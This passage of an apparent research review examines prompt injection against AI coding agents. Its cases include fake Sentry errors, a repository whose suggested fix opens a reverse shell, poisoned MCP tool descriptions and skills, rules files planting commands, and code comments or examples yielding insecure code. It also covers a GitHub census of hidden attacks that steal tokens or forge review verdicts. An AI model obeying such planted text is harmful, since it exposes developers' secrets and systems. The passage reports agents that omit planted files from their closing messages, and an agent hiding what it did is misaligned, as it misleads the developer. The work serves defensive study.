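Tenet found 2,388 organisations that it considered open to the attack, though these were not necessarily victims. It saw more than 100 agents act on injected errors in controlled testing, and confirmed that agents had run the code at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. It also reported an 85% success rate against agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

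The agents ran the code even when they had instructions to ignore such content, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. This is less surprising given that a developer who asks for an error to be fixed wants the agent to act on what the error report contains. The planted advice also looked exactly like Sentry's own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*.

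Sentry acknowledged the report but declined to change the underlying design, saying its platform could not defend against the attack. It has a point, because the key has to be public for browsers to use it, and a well-made fake error report has the same form as a real one. Sentry could still label outside text when it passes an error report to an agent, as Microsoft does with wiki pages, although the model might ignore the label.

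The other demonstration came from 0DIN, a security research team at Mozilla, on 25 June 2026. The team built a repository with a normal-looking set-up procedure for a Python program and asked Claude Code to get the program running. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, the agent installed the required packages, met a routine start-up error and ran the fix that the error message suggested. The fix fetched the harmful part from outside the repository and opened a *reverse shell*, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the developer's computer.

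TechRadar reports that every visible file in the repository passed ordinary review because the dangerous instruction arrived only when the program ran. SecurityWeek goes further and describes the repository as free of malicious instructions or code. That is true only in a narrow sense, because somebody had arranged for the error to occur and for the suggested fix to be harmful. To catch the attack, a reviewer would have had to check what the fix did. Most human developers in a hurry would probably have run it too, but an agent may follow such suggestions dozens of times a day with nobody watching.

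### Tool descriptions, plugins and skills

An agent sends the description of each connected MCP tool with every request, so a sentence planted in one description can affect tasks that never use that tool. Whoever runs the tool's server can change its description after a developer has approved the connection.

Microsoft (2026) warned about poisoned tool descriptions on 30 June, in a post by its Incident Response team. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* describes how an approved agent could mistake a poisoned description for a legitimate instruction and send out sensitive data through a normal-looking use of a tool. In another post, Microsoft gives the example of a weather tool whose data would look normal but whose description contains a hidden instruction to forward private conversations.

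Skills give outsiders more influence over an agent than tool descriptions do, because they exist to instruct it and many also include scripts. According to Liu and colleagues, publishing a skill on a public registry requires only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no code signing or security review. They cite a study by the security company Snyk that scanned 3,984 skills from the largest public registries and found critical security problems, including credential theft and backdoor installation, in 13.4%. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware. The 13.4% figure counts every scanned skill equally, regardless of how often it was installed, so it does not measure how many developers were exposed.

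### How planted text becomes a command

When a model outputs a request to run a command, the request looks the same whether the developer's task or a planted sentence led to it. The program around the model cannot distinguish the two cases, so it runs the command with the developer's permissions unless a rule blocks it or a person refuses.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured how often coding agents carry out instructions planted in rules files. They paired each of five public rules files with a public project in the matching language or framework. The projects ranged from 1,400 to 10,000 lines and included a TypeScript search application, a C++ program, a browser extension and a Python web framework. They planted 314 different instructions in the rules files, one at a time. The instructions came from an open library of harmless tests that companies use to check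 their security software, and covered 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Most instructions described the action in words and left the agent to work out the command.

The researchers tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102. In each test, they asked the agent to refactor the project according to the rules file. Refactoring means tidying code without changing what it does. Both products had permission to run any command without asking. Each test ran once and lasted at most three minutes.

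The success criterion needs some care. The researchers broke the expected command and the commands the agent actually ran into pieces, and computed

*r* = matched pieces ÷ pieces in the expected command

A test counted as a success if *r* was at least 0.2, or if any matching piece belonged to something other than ordinary set-up work such as creating a folder. An agent could meet this loose standard without finishing the job, so two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. The automatic verdict was right in 99.1% of them, and 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action.

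With Cursor choosing the model automatically, success rates ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. If the 89.6% applied evenly, the highest rate for completed attacks would be about 75%. The researchers compared editors and models only on the TypeScript project, with these results:

| Editor and model | Followed the planted instruction | Ran only ordinary commands | Ran no commands |
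|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice | 83.4% | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 8.0% | 24.8% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% | 21.3% | 26.8% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 44.9% | 11.5% |

In most of the remaining tests, the agent began the attack but did not complete it. The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Those for Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet add up to more than 100%, and the figure for Cursor with Gemini is 76.8% in the paper's text but 73.9% in its breakdown of outcomes. Neither error changes the main comparison, in which both models followed planted instructions less often in Copilot than in Cursor. The product around the model evidently affects how often it follows such instructions.

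Some of the 314 instructions were much more harmful than others. Agents complied in 91.1% of tests that asked for information about the computer or its files, and in 55.6% of the 45 tests that involved sending data out. One agent, asked to find cloud access keys, first searched the entire disk and then narrowed the search to the folders where such keys are usually kept.

The wording of the planted text mattered far more than the wording of the developer's request. Liu and colleagues tested 20 of the instructions with five versions of the request and five of the planted text, varying one at a time. Successes ranged from 15 to 19 across the versions of the request, even when the developer did not mention the rules file, and from 0 to 19 across the versions of the planted text. The 84% figure therefore applies to one style of attack. A clumsier attacker would have done much worse, and a more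 skilled one might have done better, since the researchers did not try to disguise their text.

These products and models date from 2025, so the rates may no longer hold. Liu and colleagues' 2026 article summarises the same tests and does not update the figures. The agentjacking and 0DIN demonstrations are better evidence that agents in use in mid-2026 still acted on planted text. Tenet's 85% comes from a different attack on a different set of agents than the 84%, so comparing the two figures does not show whether agents have become easier or harder to mislead.

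The study gave the agents permission to run everything, which a critic could object to. Liu and colleagues reply that many developers do the same, because constant requests for approval slow them down. In 314 further tests on the Python web framework, the planted text asked the agent to put the unwanted commands into the program's source code. The agent did so in 277 cases, or 88.2%. The planted text also asked the agent to run the file, so these tests do not show how an agent without access to a terminal would behave. But once such commands are in the source code, they run when the developer next starts the program, without needing approval from the assistant's safeguards.

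## Experiments with text planted to make generated code insecure

Attackers can also use planted text to make an assistant write insecure code. Experiments on this have had very different results. In one, more than three quarters of each model's outputs were vulnerable when a comment contained a request for insecure code. In another, rules files written to discourage safety checks had no measurable effect.

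### Insecure instructions in code comments

Munir and colleagues tested ten models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, all of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Four were base models, trained only to continue text, and six were further trained to follow instructions.

In the attack condition, each model received 700 unfinished web applications in Flask, a Python framework. Each application contained a short function that handled a visitor's request. A comment at the gap described the missing step in a way that called for insecure code. The weaknesses fell into ten classes, including SQL injection and unsafe handling of file paths. In the benign condition, the models received 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments. The prompt around the code was the same in both conditions, and each model wrote one completion per task.

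Five detectors checked every completion. They included Bandit, which scans Python code for known unsafe patterns, and a small language model. A completion counted as vulnerable if it had a finding of medium severity or higher. The vulnerable-output rate, *VR*, is the share of the 700 completions that were vulnerable. It ranged from 77.4% to 92.3% in the attack condition and from 1.7% to 5.1% in the benign condition. Between 86% and 91% of the vulnerable completions in the attack condition had a finding of high or critical severity.

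Munir and colleagues summarise the difference with two measures:

shift = *VR*(attack) − *VR*(benign)

ratio = *VR*(attack) ÷ *VR*(benign)

For Granite-4.0-H-Micro, an IBM model with 3 billion parameters, the rates were 84.1% (589 of 700 completions) and 1.7% (12 of 700). The shift is 82.4 percentage points, and the ratio, calculated from the unrounded rates, is 49.1.

The ratio is unstable because its denominator is only 12 vulnerable completions. Two more in the benign condition would have lowered the ratio to about 42 but changed the shift by 0.3 points. The ratio can also make the better of two models look worse. The base version of the same Granite model produced vulnerable code more often in both conditions, at 92.3% and 4.4%, but its ratio is only 20.8.

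Neither measure isolates the effect of the comment, because the two conditions used different tasks. Every attack task passed a visitor's input to a sensitive operation, such as a database query, while most of the benign tasks left little room for a vulnerability. For example, a function that sorts a list is very unlikely to contain SQL injection, regardless of the comment.

What is missing is the rate on the same Flask tasks with a harmless comment, which can be called *VR*(same). The shift then has two parts:

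*VR*(attack) − *VR*(benign) = [*VR*(attack) − *VR*(same)] + [*VR*(same) − *VR*(benign)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the comment, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of choosing riskier tasks. Nobody has measured *VR*(same) for these models. Munir and colleagues cite an earlier finding that roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-relevant scenarios contained weaknesses. If *VR*(same) for Granite were also 40%, the comment would account for about 44 of the 82 points, and the ratio would be 2.1 instead of 49.1. The 40% is only illustrative because it comes from a different product and different tasks, but it shows how much of the ratio the choice of tasks could explain.

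The paper acknowledges this limit and gives two reasons for not using matched tasks. The researchers had written the benign tasks independently, so the attack tasks had no secure counterparts. They also expected their detectors to flag some of the surrounding Flask code whichever comment it contained. The second reason casts some doubt on the main result, because some attack completions may have counted as vulnerable regardless of the comment.

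One detector matches code against hand-written patterns that could overlap with the weaknesses requested in the comments. When the researchers excluded it, the attack rates fell to about 62–79% for eight models and 46–54% for the other two, still far above the benign rates, which stayed at 2–5%. But for the two models with the lowest attack rates, the choice of detectors alone changed the rate by more than 20 points.

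The prompt also included an instruction to complete the parts of the code that the comments marked, so following the comment was the task itself, and a model that ignored it would have had nothing to write. In a real attack, the developer asks for one thing, and a stranger has planted instructions for another elsewhere in the context. Munir and colleagues therefore describe their result as a measure of compliance, not of how often a complete attack would succeed. The experiment is good evidence that these models will follow a comment's instructions to write insecure code, but much weaker evidence that they would do so when the developer had asked for something else.

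### Rules files that discourage safety checks

In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) kept the developer's request separate from the planted text. They chose 36 tasks from SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which an agent fills in missing code in a real C or C++ project. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the agent OpenCode with both Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

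For each of 12 types of weakness, the researchers wrote two rules files that presented leaving out defensive checks as good engineering. The milder file recommended leaving them out, and the forceful one required it. None of the files mentioned security, the task or the function the agent had to write. Each set-up attempted every task once without a rules file, once with the milder file and once with the forceful one. The developer's request was always the same.

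A completion counted as secure if it compiled and an input that had once crashed the program no longer triggered a memory error. In every condition, between 80% and 92% of completions passed the project's own tests, which checked whether the code worked.

Across the six comparisons, the malicious files changed the share of secure completions by between −8 percentage points (three fewer secure completions) and +6 percentage points (two more). In four of the six, agents wrote secure code slightly more often with the malicious file.

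Small totals like these could hide large changes that cancel out, so the researchers also compared the completions task by task. Two set-ups had results for all 36 tasks and the Qwen set-up had results for 30. Each task was tested with two malicious files, giving (36 + 36 + 30) × 2 = 204 pairs of completions with and without a file. In 174 pairs, both completions were secure or both were insecure. In 15 of the other 30, only the completion without the file was secure, and in the remaining 15, only the one with it was.

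If the files had pushed agents strongly towards insecure code, most of the 30 pairs would have favoured the completion without the file. Chance would tend to produce an even split. But an even split doesn't show that the files had no effect, because a model can write different code each time it attempts a task.

Suppose an agent writes secure code for a task in 60% of runs without the file and in 50% of runs with it. If researchers run the task once each way, the file will appear harmful in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and helpful in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. In the remaining half, both runs will have the same result. With only a few dozen such pairs, researchers can easily miss a real effect of 10 percentage points.

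The same problem affects each set-up's results. About one pair in seven differed, or about five of the 36 tasks for each file. Even if all five differences favoured the same side, chance alone would produce a split that uneven in 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.3% of experiments, just above the customary limit of 5%. Six out of six would occur by chance in 3.1%. This fits the researchers' statement that a change of fewer than six tasks cannot be distinguished from chance. The largest change they saw was three tasks.

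Combining all 204 pairs gives a somewhat firmer answer. When 30 pairs differ, chance alone usually produces a gap of up to about ten between the two counts, or about 5% of all the pairs. The result is therefore compatible with the files having reduced or increased secure code by about 5 percentage points. This calculation is rough because it treats the pairs as independent, although each completion without a file belongs to two of them. Still, an effect anywhere near the 82 points for Granite would have been obvious.

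The malicious file was the only instruction file in the project, and the researchers had refined it in a preliminary run, both of which should have helped the attacker. However, the security test detects only one weakness per task, so it could have missed an effect. The experiment also had no harmless rules file for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of the bad advice from the effect of having any rules file. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to add a harmless file and to run each task at least three times.

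### What the agents told the developer

A developer might still catch the problem if the agent's closing message mentioned the file, as about two thirds of Claude Code's did. In one case where the code was secure only without the file, Claude Code wrote that it had left out extra checks because of an instruction in the project's CLAUDE.md, and warned that malformed input could still cause an invalid memory access.

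With either model, OpenCode rarely named the file in its closing message. It named the file far more often in its reasoning, the text a model writes while working on a task, which a developer may never read. DeepSeek's reasoning described the forceful file as an attack in a third of sessions but never described the milder one that way. Across the experiment, the reasoning described the file as an attack in 18 sessions, and the closing message named the file in only four of them.

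Recognising the attack did not reliably lead to secure code either. In three of the 18 sessions, the agent wrote insecure code for a task it had completed securely without a file, and in two the reverse happened. In one of the three, DeepSeek described the file as adversarial in its reasoning and decided to disregard it, but still wrote insecure code. This could be chance, since agents also write insecure code without any file. Even so, a developer cannot treat the agent's suspicion as a sign that the code is safe.

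Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that vendors use the closing message to list every rules file that influenced a change and any suspicion about that file. This would be useful and take little effort. In 14 of the 18 sessions, the product had already produced a warning, but its closing message to the developer did not name the file.

### Vulnerable examples in a code library

Some assistants search a library of example code and add the closest matches to the prompt. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, tested what happens when an attacker has contributed to the library. They added 85 vulnerable examples in Java and C, covering ten types of weakness, to 12,053 harmless entries. They wrote one example for each task they expected a developer to request.

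The search returned three examples for each request, and every one of the 85 planted examples was among the three returned for its matching request. Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B each generated code with the chosen weakness in 68 of the 85 cases, and Code Llama 13B did so in 79. When the researchers also added security advice to the prompt, the numbers fell to 34 for Qwen, 51 for DeepSeek-Coder and 60 for Code Llama.

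Unlike the comment experiment, this one included a comparison on the same tasks. The researchers replaced each planted example with a secure version of the same function and ran Code Llama again. Code Llama still produced the weakness in 25 of 85 cases (29%), compared with 79 (93%) when given the planted examples. The planted examples therefore raised the rate by about 64 percentage points, to 3.2 times the baseline. If the researchers had used Granite's 1.7% on ordinary tasks as the baseline, the ratio would have been more than 50.

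The effect is large and the control is reasonable, but the result covers only Code Llama, which dates from 2023. The control compares insecure examples with secure ones, and Sun and colleagues found that secure code nearby can improve an agent's output, so some of the 64 points may come from the secure examples improving the code.

The attack depends heavily on guessing what developers will ask for. On 50 requests the researchers had not planned for, the search returned a planted example for only eight, and six of those outputs were vulnerable. An attacker would do best to target functions that many developers request in similar words.

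The rates also depend on which model judges the code. The researchers used the language model GLM-5.1 to decide whether each output contained the weakness. GLM-5.1 found it in 68 of Qwen's 85 outputs, while another model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, found it in all 85. Without human verdicts on the same outputs, it is hard to know which count is more accurate.

### Renamed variables in shared code

Planted text can lead an assistant to write insecure code even if the text contains no instruction or flaw. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied a malicious contributor who edits shared code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable. If an assistant later includes that code in its context, the new name can affect what it writes. In a demonstration, renaming one variable led GitHub Copilot to write a search function vulnerable to SQL injection. The researchers reported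 the problem and believe GitHub has since fixed this specific case.

They also tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the Python part of CWEval, a benchmark that checks whether code works and whether it is secure. On average, the attack succeeded in 52.26% of cases.

The 52% success rate counts only tasks that the model had completed correctly before the attack. CWEval has 25 Python tasks, and the models completed 36% to 52% of them, so each model's rate is based on roughly nine to 13 tasks. The search for a harmful edit also needed thousands of queries to the model per task on average. The 52% is therefore closer to the chance that a persistent attacker can find some edit that works than to the chance that any particular edit will work. It is still relevant to the attacker the researchers had in mind, a determined one who can copy the victim's set-up and experiment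 in private.

In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six current coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, complete Python files in which the researchers had changed only the names. All six agents ran on the same model, Qwen 3.5 27B. Names chosen to suggest an insecure method led to the intended weakness in 31.1% of completions on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral names.

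The official baseline is 0% because the researchers selected only files in which agents had not written the weakness in ten attempts. Agents could have avoided it by chance and might still write it on the eleventh. Comparing against the neutral names is better and suggests an effect of about 25 percentage points. When Chang and colleagues tried the method of Štorek and colleagues on the same kinds of weakness, it succeeded in only 2.1% of completions. The two teams used different tasks and models and counted success differently, so the difference between 52% and 2.1% doesn't show that assistants have become safer.

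### Insecure preferences in long-term memory

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT can store a user's preferences and apply them in later conversations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, studied a case with no attacker. A developer asks the assistant to remember a preference for an insecure method because it makes debugging easier, and the assistant later applies that preference to other work. The developer may have forgotten the preference, which makes it hidden context, but it is not prompt injection because the developer wrote it.

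The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok on 194 tasks in five programming languages. They ran each task three times with a stored preference and three times without one. With the preference, the rate of vulnerable code rose for every combination of assistant and language, by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. In Python, the rise was 2.7 to 13.8 points. The largest increase was for Qwen on Go tasks, from about 49% to 99%.

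This is stronger evidence of cause than the comment experiment, because the tasks are the same in both conditions and each has several runs. But the stored preferences were unusually well matched to the tasks, because the researchers derived each one from a known insecure solution to the task that followed. A typical developer's old preferences would probably matter less often. The tests of ChatGPT and Gemini date from mid-2025 and used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old.

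The assistants seldom mentioned the influence of a stored preference. In the Python tasks, ChatGPT did so in 2.3% of outputs and Gemini in 10.3%. When the researchers put the same preference in the request, both assistants mentioned it in more than half of their outputs. Security warnings were also less common with a stored preference, which a developer may have forgotten. ChatGPT gave them in 27.6% of its vulnerable outputs and Gemini in 15.2%, compared with 67.4% and 57.5% when the preference was in the request.

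Both assistants kept the original preference when a different one was stored. When the new preference directly contradicted the original, ChatGPT replaced the original. Gemini kept both entries, but the original then seemed to stop influencing the code.

### Why the results disagree

The table lists the experiments roughly in order of how closely the planted material matched the task. A positive change in the last column means more insecure code.

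| Study | Planted material | Connection to the task | Insecure code without it | Insecure code with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munir and colleagues | Comment at the gap | The comment was the task | 1.7–5.1%, on other tasks | 77.4–92.3% |
| Gadey and colleagues, Code Llama | Example code | Same function, with the flaw | 29%, with a secure example | 93% |
| Chen and colleagues | Stored preference | Described an insecure way to do the task | Varied by assistant and language | +2.7 to +50.3 points |
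| Chang and colleagues | Renamed variables | Hinted at an insecure method | 6.6%, with neutral names | 31.1% |
| Štorek and colleagues | Renamed variables | Little, but with thousands of tries | None, by selection | 52.26% |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Rules file | General advice | Varied by set-up | −6 to +8 points |

One possible explanation is that stronger models resist planted text. Munir and colleagues used small models, while Santos de Moura and colleagues used much more capable ones. Štorek and colleagues found that larger models were better than smaller ones from the same family at resisting attacks that introduced ordinary bugs, which offers some support for this explanation.

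Other results count against it. Munir and colleagues found no link between size and vulnerability, although they tested only models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, too narrow a range to learn much about the largest models. In each of their three pairs of base and instruction-trained models, the instruction-trained version was vulnerable slightly less often, by 2.7 to 8.1 points. Chang and colleagues found that OpenCode with Qwen 3.5 27B wrote the targeted weakness in 30.8% of completions with suggestive names and 13.1% with neutral ones. Malicious rules files had no clear effect on OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B, a later model of the same size. The difference between the two model versions seems too small to explain that contrast, though the languages and tasks also differed.

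The results also varied with the product around the model. With suggestive names, Gemma-4-31B wrote the targeted weakness in 75.0% of completions in OpenCode, 30.0% in Claude Code and 11.8% in Codex. The researchers prepared separate files for each combination, so this isn't a clean comparison of the products, but it makes any simple ranking of models doubtful. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the surrounding code also affected GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are among the strongest models.

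How directly the planted material relates to the task explains more of the pattern. A model can follow a comment that describes the exact step to write, or copy a vulnerable example of the requested function. A rules file that discourages checks in general doesn't specify which check to leave out, so the agent may still add one because the surrounding code calls for it.

Rules files can be an effective channel for attacks. Liu and colleagues showed that agents often carried out specific commands planted in them, and Wang and colleagues found that planted text could make agents use a package chosen by the attacker in place of a legitimate one. The instructions in those attacks were concrete. In the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the forceful rules file was more insistent than the mild one but was not tied to the particular function, and it did not produce consistently worse code.

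Comparisons within single studies show the same pattern. Suggestive names had a larger effect than neutral or random ones. Planted examples seldom affected requests that the attacker had not anticipated, and insecure neighbouring code had an effect mainly when its flaws were relevant to the new task. Štorek and colleagues' results are a partial exception because their edited context was often unrelated to the task, but thousands of attempts can make up for a weak connection.

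The results also differ partly because the studies measured insecurity differently. Munir and colleagues counted any weakness of medium severity or above, even if the comment had not requested it. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran one crashing input per task, so an agent could leave out several other checks and still pass. The comment experiment may therefore overstate the effect of planted text, and the rules-file experiment may understate it.

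Even so, measurement probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The C and C++ tests by Sun and colleagues had the same limitation but still detected a strong influence from the surrounding code. Without the pattern detector, the lowest rate in the comment experiment was still about 46%.

The directness of the planted text is the best available explanation, but no experiment has varied it alone. A good test would give the same agents the same tasks, with planted text ranging from general advice to an exact description of the insecure step. It would also include a harmless text of each kind, repeat every task several times and check the code by running it. Until then, neither the 82-point shift nor the near-zero result reliably estimates how often planted text would succeed against a working developer.

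## How much hidden text for AI agents is on GitHub

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, and found 2,281 with hidden text meant for AI agents. Only 43 of these were attacks. Most of the rest came from projects sending messages to their own agents.

### What the census covers

The largest part of the data is a complete collection of the public issues and pull requests created on GitHub between 1 June and 30 September 2026. It holds 95.1 million items but no comments, so Nakibly and Babo added about 47.6 million items, including comments and reviews, from GH Archive, a public record of activity on the site. These items go back to August 2025. In August 2026, GH Archive held only about 2% as many issues as the full collection, so the census misses most comments.

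They also examined the README files, or introductory pages, of the two million public projects that users had starred, or bookmarked, most often. A project's maintainers write its README and visitors' agents read it, whereas outsiders can write issues, which the maintainers' own agents read.

Nakibly and Babo searched issues, pull requests and comments for only one hiding method, the HTML comment, which GitHub leaves out of the page it displays. They searched READMEs for four methods, including invisible characters. Of the 107 projects whose READMEs contained hidden text for agents, 105 used HTML comments, so the researchers conclude that they missed little by searching only for HTML comments elsewhere. That inference is a bit shaky, because maintainers write READMEs, and the attackers who write issues may hide text in other ways.

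The census found invisible characters in 1,777 READMEs, nearly always for ordinary reasons such as emoji or Persian spelling. Only one README used them for an instruction to agents. The census did not include rules files, so this result isn't evidence against Pillar Security's demonstration, which hid text in one. It also left out source code, commit messages and all visible text, so its counts are minimums, and it would have missed the visible comments in Guan's attack.

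### Why keywords and templates mislead

Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub data for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by project owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms. These included 53 uses of a phrase in ordinary English, 29 reports or discussions of security problems, and 12 tests of software that detects or filters injections. Keyword searches also miss attacks that use other words or languages.

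Keyword searches work better on ordinary websites than on GitHub, where unusually many people write about prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) confirmed about half of its 31,206 matches from the open web.

The census instead began with everything hidden, whatever its wording, and narrowed it down:

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
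| Contained hidden text, not counting routine markers from bots and apps | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger language model | 13,141 |
| Not copied entirely from the project's own template | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 2,281 |

The template step removed 60% of what the second model had kept. Many projects supply a form for new issues or pull requests, with guidance in HTML comments, and GitHub copies the whole form into each new item. If a project's form contains a hidden request for AI agents to identify themselves and a thousand people open pull requests, someone counting carelessly would record a thousand people hiding text from the maintainers, even though the maintainers wrote it once themselves. To exclude these copies, the researchers compared each piece of hidden text with every version of the project's templates since August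 2025.

They then reviewed all 5,251 remaining items by hand, looking at the visible text, the project and sometimes its code. Of the 2,970 they rejected, 1,901 were false positives or came from owners testing their own agents. Another 1,028 were markers that only conventional software read, or that had no reader the researchers could find.

Manual review confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that the stronger model had labelled as attacks. The model had put the other 11 confirmed attacks in a milder category. Nobody reviewed the millions of items that the models had already discarded, and these probably include more attacks, since the stronger model mislabelled a quarter of the confirmed ones.

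### Defining an attack by its victim

The same sentence can be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote it and whose agent reads it. A maintainer may tell the project's own agent to skip a check on an issue, but a stranger who hides that instruction in an issue is trying to get past the project's security.

Nakibly and Babo therefore count hidden text as an attack when its author tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. Attackers can include a project's own maintainers. The researchers counted a case in which a project's lead developer hid an instruction in its README for visitors' agents to buy a digital token. They did not count text that owners planted in their own projects to test their own agents, or harmless probes clearly labelled as tests.

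The rule requires judging the other party's interests, which isn't always easy. One project's hidden text included an instruction for any AI agent to add a promotional header to the files it edited, even in unrelated projects. The researchers classified this as steering, although a developer who found the advert in a private codebase might well call it an attack.

### What people use hidden text for

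| Use | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent's note that it has started work on an issue |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request for code reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting agents | 345 | 15% | An instruction not to fill in the part of a form meant for a person |
| Attacks | 43 | 2% | An instruction to reveal an access token |

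The largest group surprised the researchers, who had not included it in their original categories. Some projects run several agents that use hidden comments to coordinate their work. In one project, an agent that wants to work on an issue posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds, and reads the thread again. The agent with the earliest claim gets the issue. In other projects, a maintainer or an automated build process leaves hidden instructions for an AI reviewer.

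The researchers counted a marker as coordination only if they had evidence of who wrote it and what read it. People with a role in the project wrote 94% of these markers, and the project's own bots wrote another 3%. A language model read 986 of the markers as instructions, although for 202 of these the researchers inferred the reader from the wording alone. A script belonging to the project's agent system read the other 533.

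About 40% of the steering text sets the language, tone or format of a team's AI reviewer. About another 11% is plans written for an agent and deliberately hidden from human reviewers. One contributor to pandas-stubs, a project that supports a popular Python data library, hid a plan for splitting a pull request into five. The plan was harmless, but the agents reviewing that pull request were reading text that the human reviewers didn't see.

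Restrictions mostly protect the parts of a pull request that a human should write, or require agents to identify themselves. Traps that expose automated contributors made up only 4% of the restrictions in the four-month collection. Three projects wrote 69% of these restrictions, so the practice is not yet common. It can work, though. Nakibly and Babo examined one pull request whose template contained a hidden request for the agent's name and model, which the agent had supplied.

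Hidden text for agents is becoming more common. The researchers found it in 7.0 of every million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 and 15.4 per million in September. The monthly number of new issues and pull requests also grew by 55%. Projects coordinating their own agents account for nearly all of the increase in the rate, rising from 1.9 to 10.1 per million. Excluding those projects, the rate was 5.2 per million in June and 5.3 in September, although it briefly doubled in August.

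Even the coordination figures warrant some caution, because two formats, each belonging to a single tool or project, accounted for 54% of the markers. But the practice spread from 11 projects in June to 69 in September.

### The 43 attacks

The number of attacks showed no clear trend. There were 15 in June, five in July, eight in August and four in September, and the other 11 came from the archive. Overall, about one item in 3.3 million contained an attack, and all but four of the attacks were in issues.

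In nineteen of the texts, the attackers tried to get the agent's secrets, usually access tokens or passwords. In sixteen, they tried to use the agent for some other benefit to themselves. In the remaining eight, they tried to control its verdict, for example by falsely claiming that somebody had already reviewed the issue and that the agent should let it through.

A July 2026 issue in Google's Gemini CLI project looked to maintainers like an ordinary bug report about keys that contain special characters. An attacker had added a hidden comment instructing the agent that checks new issues for duplicates to copy the project's access token to a place where a later step could leak it. The comment named a tool that the agent actually had.

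Nine of the 43 attacks included such details, which appear only in a project's workflow files, so the attackers must have read those files first. Twenty-four attacks targeted a particular kind of agent that the project ran. Seventeen of these agents sorted new issues, five worked in automated build systems and two reviewed code. Nineteen attacks were in projects owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic.

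One account supplied more than a quarter of the total. It filed the same issue in eleven of its own projects, requiring any agent that took on the work to first star all the account's projects. Without these eleven issues, the rate falls to about one attack in 4.5 million items, and the share aimed at the six companies rises from 44% to 59%.

Some of the others were probably the work of security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to confirm that a test has succeeded. Nakibly and Babo still count them because those services can receive real secrets and the victim can't tell a test from a real attack. The attacks seldom came from throwaway accounts. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still exists, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack.

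One of the attacks that the researchers describe in detail targeted the generated code itself. The owner of a small Discord game bot had a coding agent build features that players requested through the bot. One player requested a command that would secretly award a large number of points whenever anyone used it, and asked the agent to hide this from reviewers. An agent that treated the request as a specification would have written a backdoor into the game. This backdoor would only have affected points, but a request for a hidden discount in a shop's software would look much the same.

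Most of the other attackers wanted to change what agents did rather than the code they wrote. This doesn't show that nobody tries to plant insecure code, because the census left out source files, rules files and code libraries, the channels that most of those experiments used.

The hidden text tends to stay online. When the researchers checked on 10 November 2026, it was still intact in 34 of the 43 items. The account with the eleven identical issues had removed seven of them itself, and only one of the attacked projects, Microsoft's Wassette, had deleted an attack. Other maintainers had closed some issues, but an agent can still read a closed issue.

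Only four of the two million projects had an attack in their README, and two of those were renamed copies of the other two. The researchers suspected that attackers might prefer obscure new projects, so they also scanned 250,000 READMEs from projects created in one week of October 2026 and found no attacks.

### Markers that outsiders can imitate

The hidden notes that projects write for their own agents are plain text in public threads. Anyone who can comment can read the raw text, copy the format and post a note that looks the same. If an agent or script acts on a note without checking who wrote it, an outsider can influence what it does.

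The census found 47 markers in ten projects that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a check that somebody had bypassed. A convincing forgery of one of these might get malicious code into a project without review, while a false claim on an issue might only waste time.

The census shows that outsiders can write these markers, but not whether any agent would obey them. Nakibly and Babo did not examine the code that reads the markers to see whether it checks who wrote them, and they did not post imitations. They found no attacker who had copied a project's real marker. Microsoft's agent-framework was the only project with both attacks and coordination markers, and the forged note there used a format the attacker had made up.

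### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested offline whether the attacks worked by giving each of the 43 items to five language models. They took the original text of 34 items from GitHub and rebuilt the nine that somebody had deleted or edited.

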